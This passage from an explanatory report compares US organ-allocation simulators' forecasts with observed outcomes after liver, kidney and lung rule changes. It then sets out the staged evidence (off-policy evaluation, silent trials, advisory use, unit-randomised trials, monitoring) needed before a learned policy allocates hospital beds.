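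People designed all three rules, using optimisation software to explore the options for lungs. No agent learned a policy by trial and error, so the comparisons test the simulators rather than learned policies. An agent trained in one of these simulators would still inherit its errors.

### How the American simulators work

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, built one simulator for livers, one for kidneys and pancreases, and one for hearts and lungs. *Background and Methodology in Simulation Analysis* (Weaver and Pyke, 2023) describes how such simulations take real patients and donors from past years and shuffle their arrival times. A liver that arrived in March may arrive in June instead, when different people are waiting. This assumes that arrival times are unrelated to patients' and donors' characteristics.

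For each organ, the program creates a *match run*, a list of eligible patients in the order set by the allocation rule. It offers the organ to the first patient, and a statistical model uses details of the patient and the organ to estimate the chance that the patient and the transplant centre will accept. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the chance is 5%, a number below 0.05 counts as an acceptance. The program goes down the list until an offer is accepted, and then another model estimates how long the recipient will live. Patients who don't receive an organ stay on the waiting list, where they may get sicker, improve or die.

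The program also needs a limit on how many times it offers an organ before discarding it. In *Update and Validation of LSAM*, Pyke, Weaver and colleagues tried several limits for the liver simulator and kept 225 offers because it gave a discard rate closest to the real one. In reality, half of the accepted livers were accepted within about four offers, but a few took so many that the average was 23. The tuned simulator reproduced the number of transplants in each local area well but was less accurate about how sick the recipients were.

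Analysts usually run the old and new rules on the same shuffled patients and compare the two simulated results. Weaver and Pyke describe the output as what would have happened in the past period under a different rule, and note that analysts have often interpreted only the direction of the difference. Judging these results as forecasts is therefore a harder test than the simulators' builders set themselves, but it is the relevant one because the network adopts a rule for future patients.

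### Livers in 2013

Doctors rate the severity of liver disease with the MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40. Until June 2013, the network offered most livers first to patients in the donor's local area. Under a new rule called Share 35, it offered them first to anyone in the wider region with a score of at least 35.

*Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared the liver simulator's projections with data from the year before and the year after Share 35 took effect. *Early Changes in Liver Distribution Following Implementation of Share 35* (Massie, Chow and colleagues) reports what happened over the same period.

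| | Simulator | Observed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Livers shared within the region | Rise, but too large | 18.9% to 30.4% |
| Livers discarded | Fall | 10.9% to 9.8% |
| Adult transplants | Rise, but total too low | 4,133 to 4,369 |
| Deaths on the list per 100 patient-years | Fall, but number of deaths too high | 20.1 to 19.4 |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of every change. Its errors in the totals matter less because they can cancel out when two rules are compared. If a simulator predicts 3,000 deaths under the old rule and 2,900 under the new one, and the real numbers are 2,800 and 2,700, both predictions are about 7% too high but the difference between them is right. The error in regional sharing is more serious because the rule was meant to change sharing.

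The overall death rate fell by only about 3%, but it fell more among the patients the rule was meant to help. After adjusting for severity, Massie and colleagues found 30% lower mortality on the waiting list among patients whose MELD score started above 30, and no clear change among the others. The median distance livers traveled rose from 61 to 91 miles. Opponents had feared that longer journeys would damage the livers, but their time on ice stayed at about six hours.

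A comparison of two years can't prove that the rule caused all of this. For example, centres listed about 4% more new patients in the second year, and the supply of livers grew.

### Kidneys in 2014

The kidney rule of December 2014 made several changes at once. It reserved the best fifth of kidneys mainly for the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. It counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients listed years later. It gave high priority to *sensitised* patients, whose antibodies would attack the organs of most donors. It also let patients with blood type B receive some kidneys from donors with a subtype of blood type A.

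Israni, Salkowski and colleagues published the forecasts in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States* before the rule took effect. They predicted almost no change in the number of transplants (11,599 a year instead of 11,531) but a rise in recipients' median survival from 11.8 to 12.7 years. They expected more transplants for adults under 50, fewer for older patients and little change by race.

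*Projection versus Reality* (Gustafson, Israni and colleagues, 2016) checked the forecasts against the first nine months under the new rule. The changes in the table are probably in percentage points of all transplants.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +1 | almost +6 |
| Hispanic patients | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Patients incompatible with 99% of donors | +0.3 | +2 |
| Patients incompatible with 100% of donors (rounded) | +2 | +9 |
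| Kidneys shared beyond the local area | +2 | almost +10 |
| Patients with blood type B | +5 | +0.5 |
| Patients aged 18 to 34 | +5 | +4 |

The simulator again predicted the direction of every change correctly, but the actual changes ranged from a tenth to almost seven times the forecast. It also predicted the age distribution of waiting-list deaths well. Nine months of data are too few to test the forecast of longer survival, one of the main arguments for the rule.

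The simulations may have been wrong about blood type B because the network later required each centre to set its own criteria before its type B patients could receive the type A kidneys. Israni and colleagues knew that the simulations left this out and expected it to affect few patients. If many centres were slow to set criteria, most type B patients would have gained nothing from the new rule.

The figure for Black patients may partly reflect which patients the centres listed. Israni and colleagues note that Black patients often join the list late. Once years on dialysis counted, it became much more worthwhile to list someone who had already spent six years on it, because they would start near the front of the queue. The simulator replayed patients from 2010, so it could not include anyone whom a centre listed because of the new rule.

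The simulators predicted too little sharing of kidneys and too much sharing of livers, so multiplying every forecast by the same factor to correct the errors would make some forecasts worse. Gustafson and colleagues say that forecasts from these simulators tend to be too conservative, and most of the kidney figures fit that description.

### Lungs in 2023

The old lung rule sorted patients into groups, such as patients within 250 nautical miles who had the donor's blood type, and ranked them within each group. On 9 March 2023 the network replaced the groups with a single score for every patient, an approach called *continuous distribution*. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one each counted for 25% of the points. The rest depended on how hard the patient was to match, whether the patient was a child or had once donated an organ, and how easily the lungs could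 reach the patient.

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a collaboration with the network to help choose these weights, which combined machine learning, simulation and optimisation to show how much each choice would set back other goals. Of the three changes, this one was developed in the way most similar to how a learning agent works, because software searched many possible policies for good ones. The simulations predicted that the new rule would cut waiting-list mortality by about 20%.

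The first-year results come from *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) and *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*, a summary by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 281 | 327 |
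| Share of donors' lungs transplanted | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| Median distance from donor to centre, nautical miles | 192 | 385 |

Mortality on the list fell by 29%, more than forecast. This result shows no sign that the search had exploited the simulator's errors, but the rule doesn't account for the whole fall. An allocation rule mainly determines who gets the lungs and has much less influence on how many there are. The share of donated lungs that surgeons transplanted rose only from 17.0% to 17.5%, which by itself would raise the number of transplants by about 3%. The rest of the 16% increase in the transplant rate must come from more donors or from patients spending less time on the list. The 2024 OPTN/SRTR annual report on lungs describes a large increase in donors, especially older donors and those whose hearts had stopped.

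More donors would have reduced deaths under the old rule too. The results are therefore compatible with the forecast of 20% but don't confirm it. Rerunning the simulator with the real arrivals would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the extra donors.

### The patients with blood type O

The average improved from the start, but patients with blood type O, a large group, did worse. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are also suitable for patients of every other blood type. The old rule protected type O patients by putting patients who shared the donor's blood type in a separate group. The new score instead gave type O patients extra points, but too few at first, so more type O lungs went to other patients.

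In the first six months after the new lung policy took effect, transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*. The network had already noticed a fall in the three-month data and changed the scale for blood type on 27 September 2023. The transplant rate for type O patients then rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years, similar to the rate before the new policy.

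Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) call the disadvantage unintentional in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The network found and corrected it in under seven months because it had planned a review at three months and had the data to compare results by blood type. Overall mortality fell, so without that check the rule change would have looked like a complete success.

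After the correction, about 14.5% of type O lungs still went to patients with other blood types, according to the second year's results presented to the network's lung committee (OPTN, 2025). In Shin and colleagues' data for 2017 to 2019, type O accounted for 50.3% of donors and 47.4% of patients. With the same mix, losing 14.5% of type O lungs would leave type O patients with about 43% of all lungs ($0.855 \times 50.3$), which is less than their share of patients, even though there are enough type O donors.

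The committee was also concerned about patients with diseases of the blood vessels in the lungs, who were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting, even after a review board had granted them extra priority. The score may underestimate how urgently they need a transplant. According to Shin and colleagues, the rest of the two-year report showed similar short-term survival after transplants under both rules and no clear increase in deaths or removals from the waiting list among the sickest patients.

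### How surgeons and centres respond to a new rule

Gustafson and colleagues attribute the errors in the kidney forecasts mainly to changes in behaviour. The simulator relied on historical data and couldn't predict that centres would change which patients they listed and which organs they accepted. Israni and colleagues had warned before the rule took effect that the simulator couldn't predict changes in organ acceptance.

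Surgeons have good reasons to change which kidneys they accept when allocation rules change. Suppose a patient is offered a kidney that should last 8 years. A better one would last 11, but each year of waiting is as bad for the patient as losing 2 years of a working kidney. Waiting is worthwhile if the better kidney arrives within 18 months. If a new rule moves the patient up the list and cuts the expected wait from two years to one, the surgeon should stop accepting kidneys like the first one. A simulator that learned from the old records will still simulate surgeons accepting them.

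Small changes in acceptance can matter as much as the rule itself. In a simple version of the liver simulator, each liver goes to up to 225 patients in turn, and each patient accepts with probability $p$. The chance that nobody accepts is

$$(1-p)^{225}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 10.4%, close to the real discard rate before Share 35. If $p$ rises to 1.05%, the discard rate falls to 9.3%. That drop of 1.1 percentage points is as large as the whole fall in discards after Share 35. Real acceptance varies widely between livers, so the actual sensitivity will differ, but forecasting discards requires predicting acceptance very accurately.

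The records can also mislead because the old rule determined which offers surgeons saw. Before Share 35, a liver usually reached the wider region only after every suitable local patient had refused it, so 29.7% of the riskiest tenth of livers left the local area, compared with 18.1% of the safest tenth. Afterwards the pattern reversed, with 31.6% of the riskiest tenth and 35.5% of the safest tenth leaving. Surgeons who had learned to distrust livers from elsewhere now had reason to reconsider. An acceptance model can account for a liver's measured quality, but not for the fact that an offer from another area no longer implies that several other surgeons have declined it.

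Centres can also request exceptions that give a patient extra priority. The number of patient listings with at least one such request rose from 169 to 307 in the year after the lung rule changed. Weiss and Hawkins report that monthly requests fell and then levelled off after the correction for blood type, so some earlier requests may have been meant to make up for the missing points.

Staff may also stop following the order of the list. In *allocation out of sequence*, they give an organ to someone other than the next patient on the match run, often because they fear it will otherwise go to waste. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that preliminary analyses in October 2025 found a rise in this practice that correlated with the 2023 lung rule. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, but lungs were travelling twice as far as before, which makes each placement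 harder to arrange. A simulator that always makes offers in order can't predict the effects of skipping patients.

The network's board responded with an emergency change. It raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favours patients near the donor, from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight by about an eighteenth. The agency expects shorter journeys and better compliance, but doesn't expect the change to end the practice. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), part of a campaign against the change, objects that the lung committee voted against it unanimously and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients who are hard to match. The new weights are now in effect, according to HRSA, so registry data can be used to check whether those patients fare worse, although, as with the first year's results, a change in the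 number of donors could hide the effect.

### When the patients themselves change

A simulator that replays old records also assumes that future patients and donors will resemble past ones. In *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation*, Gunsalus, Rose and colleagues (2024) attribute some past forecasting errors to rapid changes in who needs and who donates organs. For example, new drugs have improved the lungs of many people with cystic fibrosis so much that far fewer need a transplant. By extending recent trends, Gunsalus and colleagues projected 70% fewer candidates in the group that includes cystic fibrosis for 2021 to 2027 than in the preceding period. They projected 56% more candidates with diseases of the blood vessels in the lungs, the group the lung committee is now concerned about.

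Their alternative is to generate synthetic patients and donors from a statistical model of how characteristics are related. The model might first draw a patient's type of disease, then an age typical of that disease, then lung function typical of both. Users can change the mix of diseases, and the other characteristics change with it. In a test on the period the data came from, the synthetic proportions in each category were within one percentage point of the real ones.

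This also allows a simulation to include people whom centres have historically failed to list. A simulator that replays the waiting list leaves those people out, so it can't show whether a new rule would help them. But the user still has to guess how the population will change, and a realistic set of patients doesn't show how surgeons will behave.

### Can a simulator model the decision to accept?

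Two recent simulators model the acceptance of organ offers in more detail. *simKAP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) models kidney allocation in Australia, where a kidney goes to a patient anywhere in the country if that patient's score is high enough and otherwise stays in the donor's state. When the program simply gave each kidney to the patient with the highest score, 45% of kidneys went through the national scheme, compared with about 25% in reality.

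The fuller version works down the list and considers four possible reasons to accept, such as whether the donor and patient live in the same state. The chance that a patient accepts is

$$p = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PRA}}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{H}{50}\right),$$

where PRA measures sensitisation from 0 to 100 and $H$ counts mismatches between the tissue types of donor and patient, with some mismatches counting double. A patient with a PRA of 20 and an $H$ of 4 accepts with probability $0.80 \times 0.92 = 0.74$. At a PRA of 95, the probability is 0.05.

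Ignoring refusals had clearly been a large source of error. Adding these decisions brought the split between national and state allocation closer to reality. When the simulation also let patients join and leave the waiting list over time, the overall measure of mismatch with the records fell from 0.30 to 0.15.

The formula is less convincing as a description of how people decide. A highly sensitised patient may wait years for a compatible kidney and has strong reason to accept one, so the low acceptance probability seems to reflect the difficulty of finding a match rather than reluctance. Taken literally, the formula implies that a patient with a PRA of 100 never accepts, yet such patients made some of the largest gains under the 2014 American rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested two invented allocation rules in the simulator, but they had no real rule change to compare the results with.

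Shin and colleagues' simulator, MoLAPS, is more detailed. It replays 10,279 lung patients and 8,289 donors from 2017 to 2019. For patient $i$ and donor $j$, the chance of acceptance is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma^\top X_{ij}}},$$

where $X_{ij}$ lists features of the patient, the donor and the offer, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each feature. SRTR estimated the weights from real offers. Shin and colleagues then adjusted five of the numbers in this model, along with the maximum number of offers, until the simulator matched four national figures, including the number of unused lungs and the length of the waiting list.

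The simulator also has to estimate what would have happened to anyone who received a transplant in reality but doesn't get one in the simulation. It finds a similar patient who never had a transplant and had a similar predicted chance of survival, then copies that patient's remaining time on the list and reason for leaving it. This is more careful than the ventilator study's assumption of immediate death, but it is still open to confounding by severity if doctors passed over the matched patient for reasons missing from the records.

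Shin and colleagues tested MoLAPS on the years they had used to tune it and on 2016, when an older allocation rule was in force.

| | 2017–2019, real | 2017–2019, simulated | 2016, real | 2016, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 7,352 | 7,345 | 2,222 | 2,149 |
| Deaths on the list | 516 | 507 | 163 | 276 |
| All removals without a transplant | 1,607 | 1,621 | 543 | 768 |
| Still waiting at the end | 1,320 | 1,333 | 1,350 | 1,201 |

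The simulator fits 2017 to 2019 extremely well, though tuning produced part of that fit. For 2016, it predicts 69% too many deaths. Shin and colleagues expected some mismatch because they ran the 2016 patients through a simulator set up for the later rule, and they treat the result as a robustness check rather than a full validation. But the later rule is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The simulation produced 73 fewer transplants and 113 more deaths than actually occurred. Even if every patient who missed a transplant had died, that would explain only 73 of the extra deaths. The other 40 must come from giving lungs to different patients or from errors in how the simulated patients' illnesses progress. Actual deaths under the later rule, 199 in 2018 and 135 in 2019, also give no sign that it was so much deadlier.

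A simulator can also predict totals well but be wrong about who receives the organs. In the tuning years, MoLAPS assigns 2,204 transplants to patients aged 65 to 74, who actually received 2,439, and too many to patients under 50. Shin and colleagues report that a statistical test found no significant difference by age, but the test appears to have treated percentages as counts from a sample of 100 patients. With more than 7,000 transplants, a gap of 235 is far too large to be chance. An agent trained in this simulator could misjudge how a new rule would affect older patients.

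Both simulators reproduce the existing system better because they include refusals. Neither solves the problem that Gustafson and colleagues identified, because the acceptance model stays the same when the rule changes. Weaver and Pyke suggest testing a new rule under several acceptance models, for example one in which surgeons strongly avoid distant organs and another in which distance hardly matters. The choice of rule doesn't depend on predicting behaviour if the new rule is better under every model. If it is better under only some, analysts need to find out which models best match how surgeons would respond. Records from past rule changes could help to set the range of models to test, since they show how acceptance shifted each time.

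### From simulated rules to learned policies

Faster simulators make it practical for an agent to learn in simulation. MoLAPS completes 100 runs of a simulated year in under three minutes on many processors, compared with an estimated 45 minutes for the older lung simulator. But the agent would compare far more policies than any committee could, including some quite unlike past ones. The transplant simulators have usually predicted correctly whether a modest change would help a group, but their predictions of how much it would help have been poor. This could mislead an agent making trade-offs. For example, extra priority for type B kidney patients was forecast to produce a gain of 5 points but produced only 0.5. An agent relying on that forecast might have given up a 3-point gain for another group in exchange.

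There is much less evidence from policies that agents have learned. Researchers tested the ventilator, heart laboratory and Bologna agents only on replayed records or in simulation. Greece's border-testing algorithm worked in practice, but it learned from real test results, which could show within days that a prediction was wrong. For an agent that allocates organs, data on how long patients survive may take years to collect.

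## What must be shown before a learned policy allocates real care?

Hospitals that use software to manage beds mostly use it to forecast. At University College London Hospitals, for example, a model estimates how many patients in the emergency department will need a bed, and bed planners decide how to respond. If the forecast is wrong, they find out within hours. A learned allocation policy would recommend or decide who gets a bed. Its mistakes are much harder to notice, because nobody sees how a patient who was refused a bed would have fared with one.

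Evidence for such a policy has to come in stages, each exposing patients to slightly more risk than the last. The order below is close to the one Zhao proposes.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on past records | Whether the policy looks better than past care | Few comparable records, or a gain that vanishes under another reasonable method or reward |
| Silent running | Whether live data arrive in time and local predictions hold | Missing data, poor forecasts, or advice that reviewing doctors find dangerous |
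| Advice that staff may refuse | How staff use the advice | Staff accept obvious errors, or reject good advice |
| Randomised trial of whole units | What happens to everyone who needed the resource | More deaths, overall or in one group |
| Monitored use | Whether the benefit lasts | Waits, patients or outcomes move outside limits set in advance |

### Evaluating a policy on old records

The oldest method of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to act as the new policy would:

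$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward in record $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, and $b$ is the doctors' probability of taking it. If doctors admit 40% of patients like the man with pneumonia and the new policy admits all of them, each patient the doctors admitted counts 2.5 times and each patient they refused counts zero times.

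The weights multiply over a patient's stay. If doctors agree with the new policy four times in five, about 1% of records still match it after 20 decisions ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$), and each of those counts 87 times. An estimate from 10,000 patients then depends on only about 115 of them.

Hargrave and colleagues measured how badly this works in EpiCare, a simulator in which the true value of a policy is known. EpiCare generates imaginary diseases with hidden stages, 16 possible treatments and symptoms that only hint at the stage. For each of eight diseases, they simulated a trial of 131,072 patients in which treatments were chosen partly at random at every step. They trained several learning methods on the trial data and compared them with a simulated doctor who knows how well each treatment works on average but can't see the hidden stage.

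Four methods beat this standard care, and conservative Q-learning did best. Three of the four also caused fewer adverse events. But no method beat standard care with fewer than 2,048 patients. The largest real trial of this design had 2,876 patients, and typical clinical trials have hundreds. With fewer than 256 patients, an ordinary deep Q-network did worse than choosing treatments at random.

The team then estimated each policy's score from another 131,072 simulated patients and compared the estimate with the policy's actual score. The table gives the root-mean-square error of these estimates for a policy that imitates past treatment and the best learned policy.

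| Evaluation method | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| The same, with weights rescaled to sum to one | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| Importance sampling step by step | 2.3 | 56.0 |
| Step by step, rescaled | 6.7 | 46.9 |
| A model that predicts the reward | 12.3 | 106.4 |

In the one disease for which Hargrave and colleagues give enough detail, conservative Q-learning scored 79 and standard care scored somewhere between 43 and 49, a lead of 30 to 36 points. Four of the five evaluation methods had typical errors larger than that lead. Evaluation worked well mainly for policies that copied past care, and hospitals have the least reason to evaluate those policies.

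The source of the training data also mattered. When the deep Q-network learned from records of standard care instead of the randomised trial, its score in that disease fell from 77 to −60. Hospital records resemble the standard-care data but are harder to learn from, because real doctors also respond to signs such as frailty and confusion that the records may leave out, while EpiCare's simulated doctor uses only recorded information. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which tested a later method on EpiCare, says the benchmark is no substitute for clinical validation.

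Newer work on real records shows another way that results can mislead. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) trained agents to choose drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using records from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The reward was based mainly on each patient's disability three months later. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate network to estimate the value of a fixed policy, estimated a small gain over the doctors (+0.0069, p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimated gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The second result also passed a standard check for hidden confounding, which estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.

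The check missed the problem because the distortion came from a recorded variable, the severity of the stroke. Severity strongly affects disability at three months, so the reward partly measured how ill patients had been at the start. Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference from that prediction. With this correction, the gain shrank to +0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). Rhee estimates that the correction can also remove about a quarter of a true effect, so the result doesn't prove that the policy was useless, but it does show that the original gain was poor evidence. A reward based on survival in intensive care would need to be tested in the same way.

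Rhee also compared fitted Q-evaluation with the shortcut of taking a policy's value from the agent's own estimates. The shortcut produced estimated gains 5 to 131 times larger.

The choice of reward can decide which policies look good. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained agents to set ventilators for COVID-19 patients, using data from 1,118 Dutch admissions. Of the 138,240 policies they produced, 17,182 did well on the first evaluation. They then changed the weight given to short-term improvements in breathing relative to final outcomes such as death, and 44% of those 17,182 no longer did well. A hospital should run this test early, because it needs only computer time.

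Evaluating an allocation policy is harder still. If researchers treat each patient's stay as a separate record, the calculation ignores the limit on beds, and "admit everyone" may look like the best policy. They have to evaluate the history of the whole unit instead, and a unit that makes 10 admission decisions a day makes 300 a month. Even if doctors agree with the new policy 99% of the time, only about one month in 20 matches it throughout ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At 90% agreement, it is about one month in 50 trillion. Methods that avoid multiplying importance weights across decisions have to model how the unit changes from one decision to the next. This amounts to building a simulator, which must then be checked for accuracy. Past records can therefore rule out a bad allocation policy but can rarely show that a policy is good.

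### The diabetes precedent

A regulator has already accepted a simulator in place of one stage of testing. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and too much or too little can kill them. In 2008 the FDA allowed insulin-dosing algorithms to be tested on a simulator with 300 virtual patients, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, instead of on animals. Frost and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator of this kind.

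The simulator had helped developers discard bad algorithms before anyone used them, but trials in people remained necessary. In one six-month randomised trial published in 2019, 112 people used an automated insulin system and 56 used a sensor and pump without the automation. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second.

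One person's glucose levels are much easier to simulate than a hospital's operations. Physiologists have measured how the body absorbs sugar and responds to insulin, so the model's equations describe known processes. A sensor gives a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and a dose shows its effect within hours. The same person receives thousands of doses, so researchers can fit the model to that person and check its next prediction. By contrast, the decision whether to give a patient an intensive care bed is made once, and the outcome may take weeks. A hospital model must also account for effects that a glucose model can ignore: giving one patient a bed can leave another without one, and surgeons and ward staff may change how they work when the hospital adopts new software.

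*ResidencyRL* used simulated practice to improve a language model at a different task, holding consultations. Google researchers trained the model on about 57,000 generated cases. Doctors then preferred it to the original in 87.6% of 97 blinded comparisons. In deliberately difficult cases, training reduced the rate of missed warning signs from 45.5% to 31.5%. But the share of patients the model judged less urgent than they were stayed about the same (4.0% before training and 4.5% after), and an allocation policy would have to get that judgement right.

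The doctors found 99 of 100 simulated conversations realistic, but the researchers say prospective studies are needed to determine whether the model transfers to real patients. The model also treats one patient at a time and never receives the results of the tests it orders, so its success is weak evidence that it could divide beds among patients.

### Silent running

In silent running, the policy receives live data and a computer records its advice without showing it to staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* says this stage has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation. The review found 75 silent trials in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology.

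A silent trial exposes many practical problems that old records hide. A blood result may carry the time the sample was taken, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. The records then suggest that an agent had the result when it made its decision, but on the ward it would not have. A bed may also look free on the computer while a cleaner is still working in the room. The review *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes silent trials as a way to obtain local evidence of performance, fairness and safety. Each hospital needs its own evidence because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, as a member of the review team warns in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

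Running an allocation policy silently can test every prediction that doesn't depend on acting on its advice. If the policy predicts four discharges by morning, the hospital can compare that with the actual number. Doctors can also review cases in which the policy would have chosen a different patient, preferably without knowing which choice came from the computer.

A silent run can't test a sequence of the policy's own decisions. Suppose the policy recommends admitting the man with pneumonia on Monday, but the doctors admit the woman who has had surgery. On Tuesday the policy makes its next recommendation with the woman in the unit and the man on a ward. If the policy tends to fill the unit with long-staying patients, a silent run will never show this. A silent run also can't measure survival under the policy, because no patient's care changes.

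### Advice that doctors may refuse

Once staff see the policy's advice, the hospital is testing both the policy and how staff respond to it. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, and that good software can still do harm if they trust it too much or tire of its alerts.

How staff override a policy's recommendations can matter as much as the quality of those recommendations. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations that differ from what the doctors would have done, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. On average, each good one saves 0.02 lives and each bad one causes 0.10 extra deaths.

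| How staff respond | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 900 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Reject one in five at random | 720 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Reject most of the bad advice and little of the good | 810 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Reject mostly good advice | 630 | 90 | 3.6 |

Doctors nearly double the benefit if they recognise most of the bad advice, but can remove more than half of it if they override whenever their own patient loses the bed. Such overrides may also favour patients with a persistent consultant or a family who know whom to call. A hospital can't count on human review as a safeguard until it has measured which row of the table matches how its own doctors override. It should record every override with a reason, and compare how often staff override for different groups of patients.

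Over-reliance is harder to detect, because a doctor who accepts only good advice and one who accepts all advice leave the same record when the advice is good. One way to tell them apart is to run a drill with simulated patients in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. If staff accept the wrong advice, the hospital shouldn't move on to real use.

Practical faults also appear at this stage. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the company Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool based on a language model, at its clinics. Observers who followed clinicians found that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, which testing before the rollout had not shown. When someone must assign a bed within minutes, late advice may be useless, or dangerous if the patients have changed in the meantime.

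### Why a trial must randomise whole units

Most drug trials randomly assign each patient to a treatment. This doesn't work for beds, because giving one patient a bed takes it from another.

Suppose 100 patients each need a bed, but only 40 are available, and a bed raises any patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Researchers let the agent request beds for 50 of the patients, chosen at random, while doctors request them for the other 50. The agent is no better than the doctors at choosing patients, but it makes requests faster, so its patients get 30 beds and the doctors' patients get 10.

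| | Agent's patients | Doctors' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average gain in survival | 6 points | 2 points |

The trial finds a four-point advantage for the agent, but the 40 beds save four lives with or without it, and they would still save four if the agent requested beds for everyone. Such a trial can also understate an agent's benefit. An agent that frees beds sooner, as the ventilator agent apparently did, also helps the doctors' patients, and a comparison within the same unit would miss that benefit.

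Researchers therefore have to randomise whole groups of patients who share resources. If two wards share an intensive care unit, both must follow the same policy, which usually means randomising hospitals. The French trial of intensive care for older patients did this. A trial of a learned policy must also count deaths among everyone who needed the resource, including those who never received it.

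This makes trials much larger, because patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so each one adds less new information. If $m$ is the number of patients per unit and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a unit, the trial needs

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times as many patients. With 500 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about six times as many. A trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 12% would need about 2,030 patients in each arm if it could randomise individuals. Randomising units, it needs about 12,200, or 25 units in each arm. To detect a fall from 15% to 14%, it would need 233 units in each arm, more than most countries could recruit.

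A trial needs fewer units if each one alternates between the policy and usual care in random order, because each unit is then compared with itself. The periods must be long enough for patients admitted under one rule to leave before counting begins under the other. The policy can also run during usual care without clinicians seeing its output, as Penda's tool did in the comparison group. Researchers then know which decisions would have differed and can look for an effect in those cases.

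Such trials are still rare. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found that almost none tested semi-autonomous systems.

### Drift, surges and breakdowns

A successful trial shows that a policy worked in particular hospitals and years. Patients, treatments and staffing then change, which is called drift. Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's actions, outcomes for subgroups, overrides and data quality, and having a plan to withdraw the policy if these shift.

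Tracking deaths alone would reveal harm too slowly. A 20-bed unit that is 90% full, with an average stay of four days, treats about 1,640 patients a year. Detecting a rise in the death rate from 15% to 16% takes about 10,000 patients, or six years. Longer stays could be detected sooner by tracking waits for a bed, since a 5.6% increase in the average stay almost triples the wait there. Hospitals that use the same policy should pool their data on deaths and each check their own waits every week.

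The policy also changes the records from which its successor will learn. If it stops giving beds to one kind of patient, the hospital soon has no recent evidence of how a bed affects them. Zhao warns that giving a group less care can make it appear to benefit less, which seems to justify giving it less again. A partial remedy is to choose between two patients by lottery when their estimated benefits are nearly equal. Neither patient loses much by the policy's own estimate, and the lottery provides randomised evidence about the cases where that estimate matters most.

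Surges are a harder problem. An agent trained with at most 25 people waiting will still produce a ranking when 60 are waiting, and nothing in the ranking will show that it may be less reliable. The hospital should write down the range of arrivals, staffing and illness in which the policy has been tested, and switch to another rule when conditions fall outside that range. Unfortunately, a surge is when a good allocation policy would help most. Training in simulated surges can extend the range, but a simulator fitted to ordinary months is based on little evidence about how exhausted staff behave during a surge.

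Hospitals need the same fallback when the network fails or an attack shuts down the records system. Automated insulin pumps, for example, return to a preset dose if the sensor loses its signal. For beds, the equivalent is a short written rule that staff can apply with pen and paper. Staff need to practise using it with the system switched off, or they will forget how to allocate beds without the system.

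### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation.

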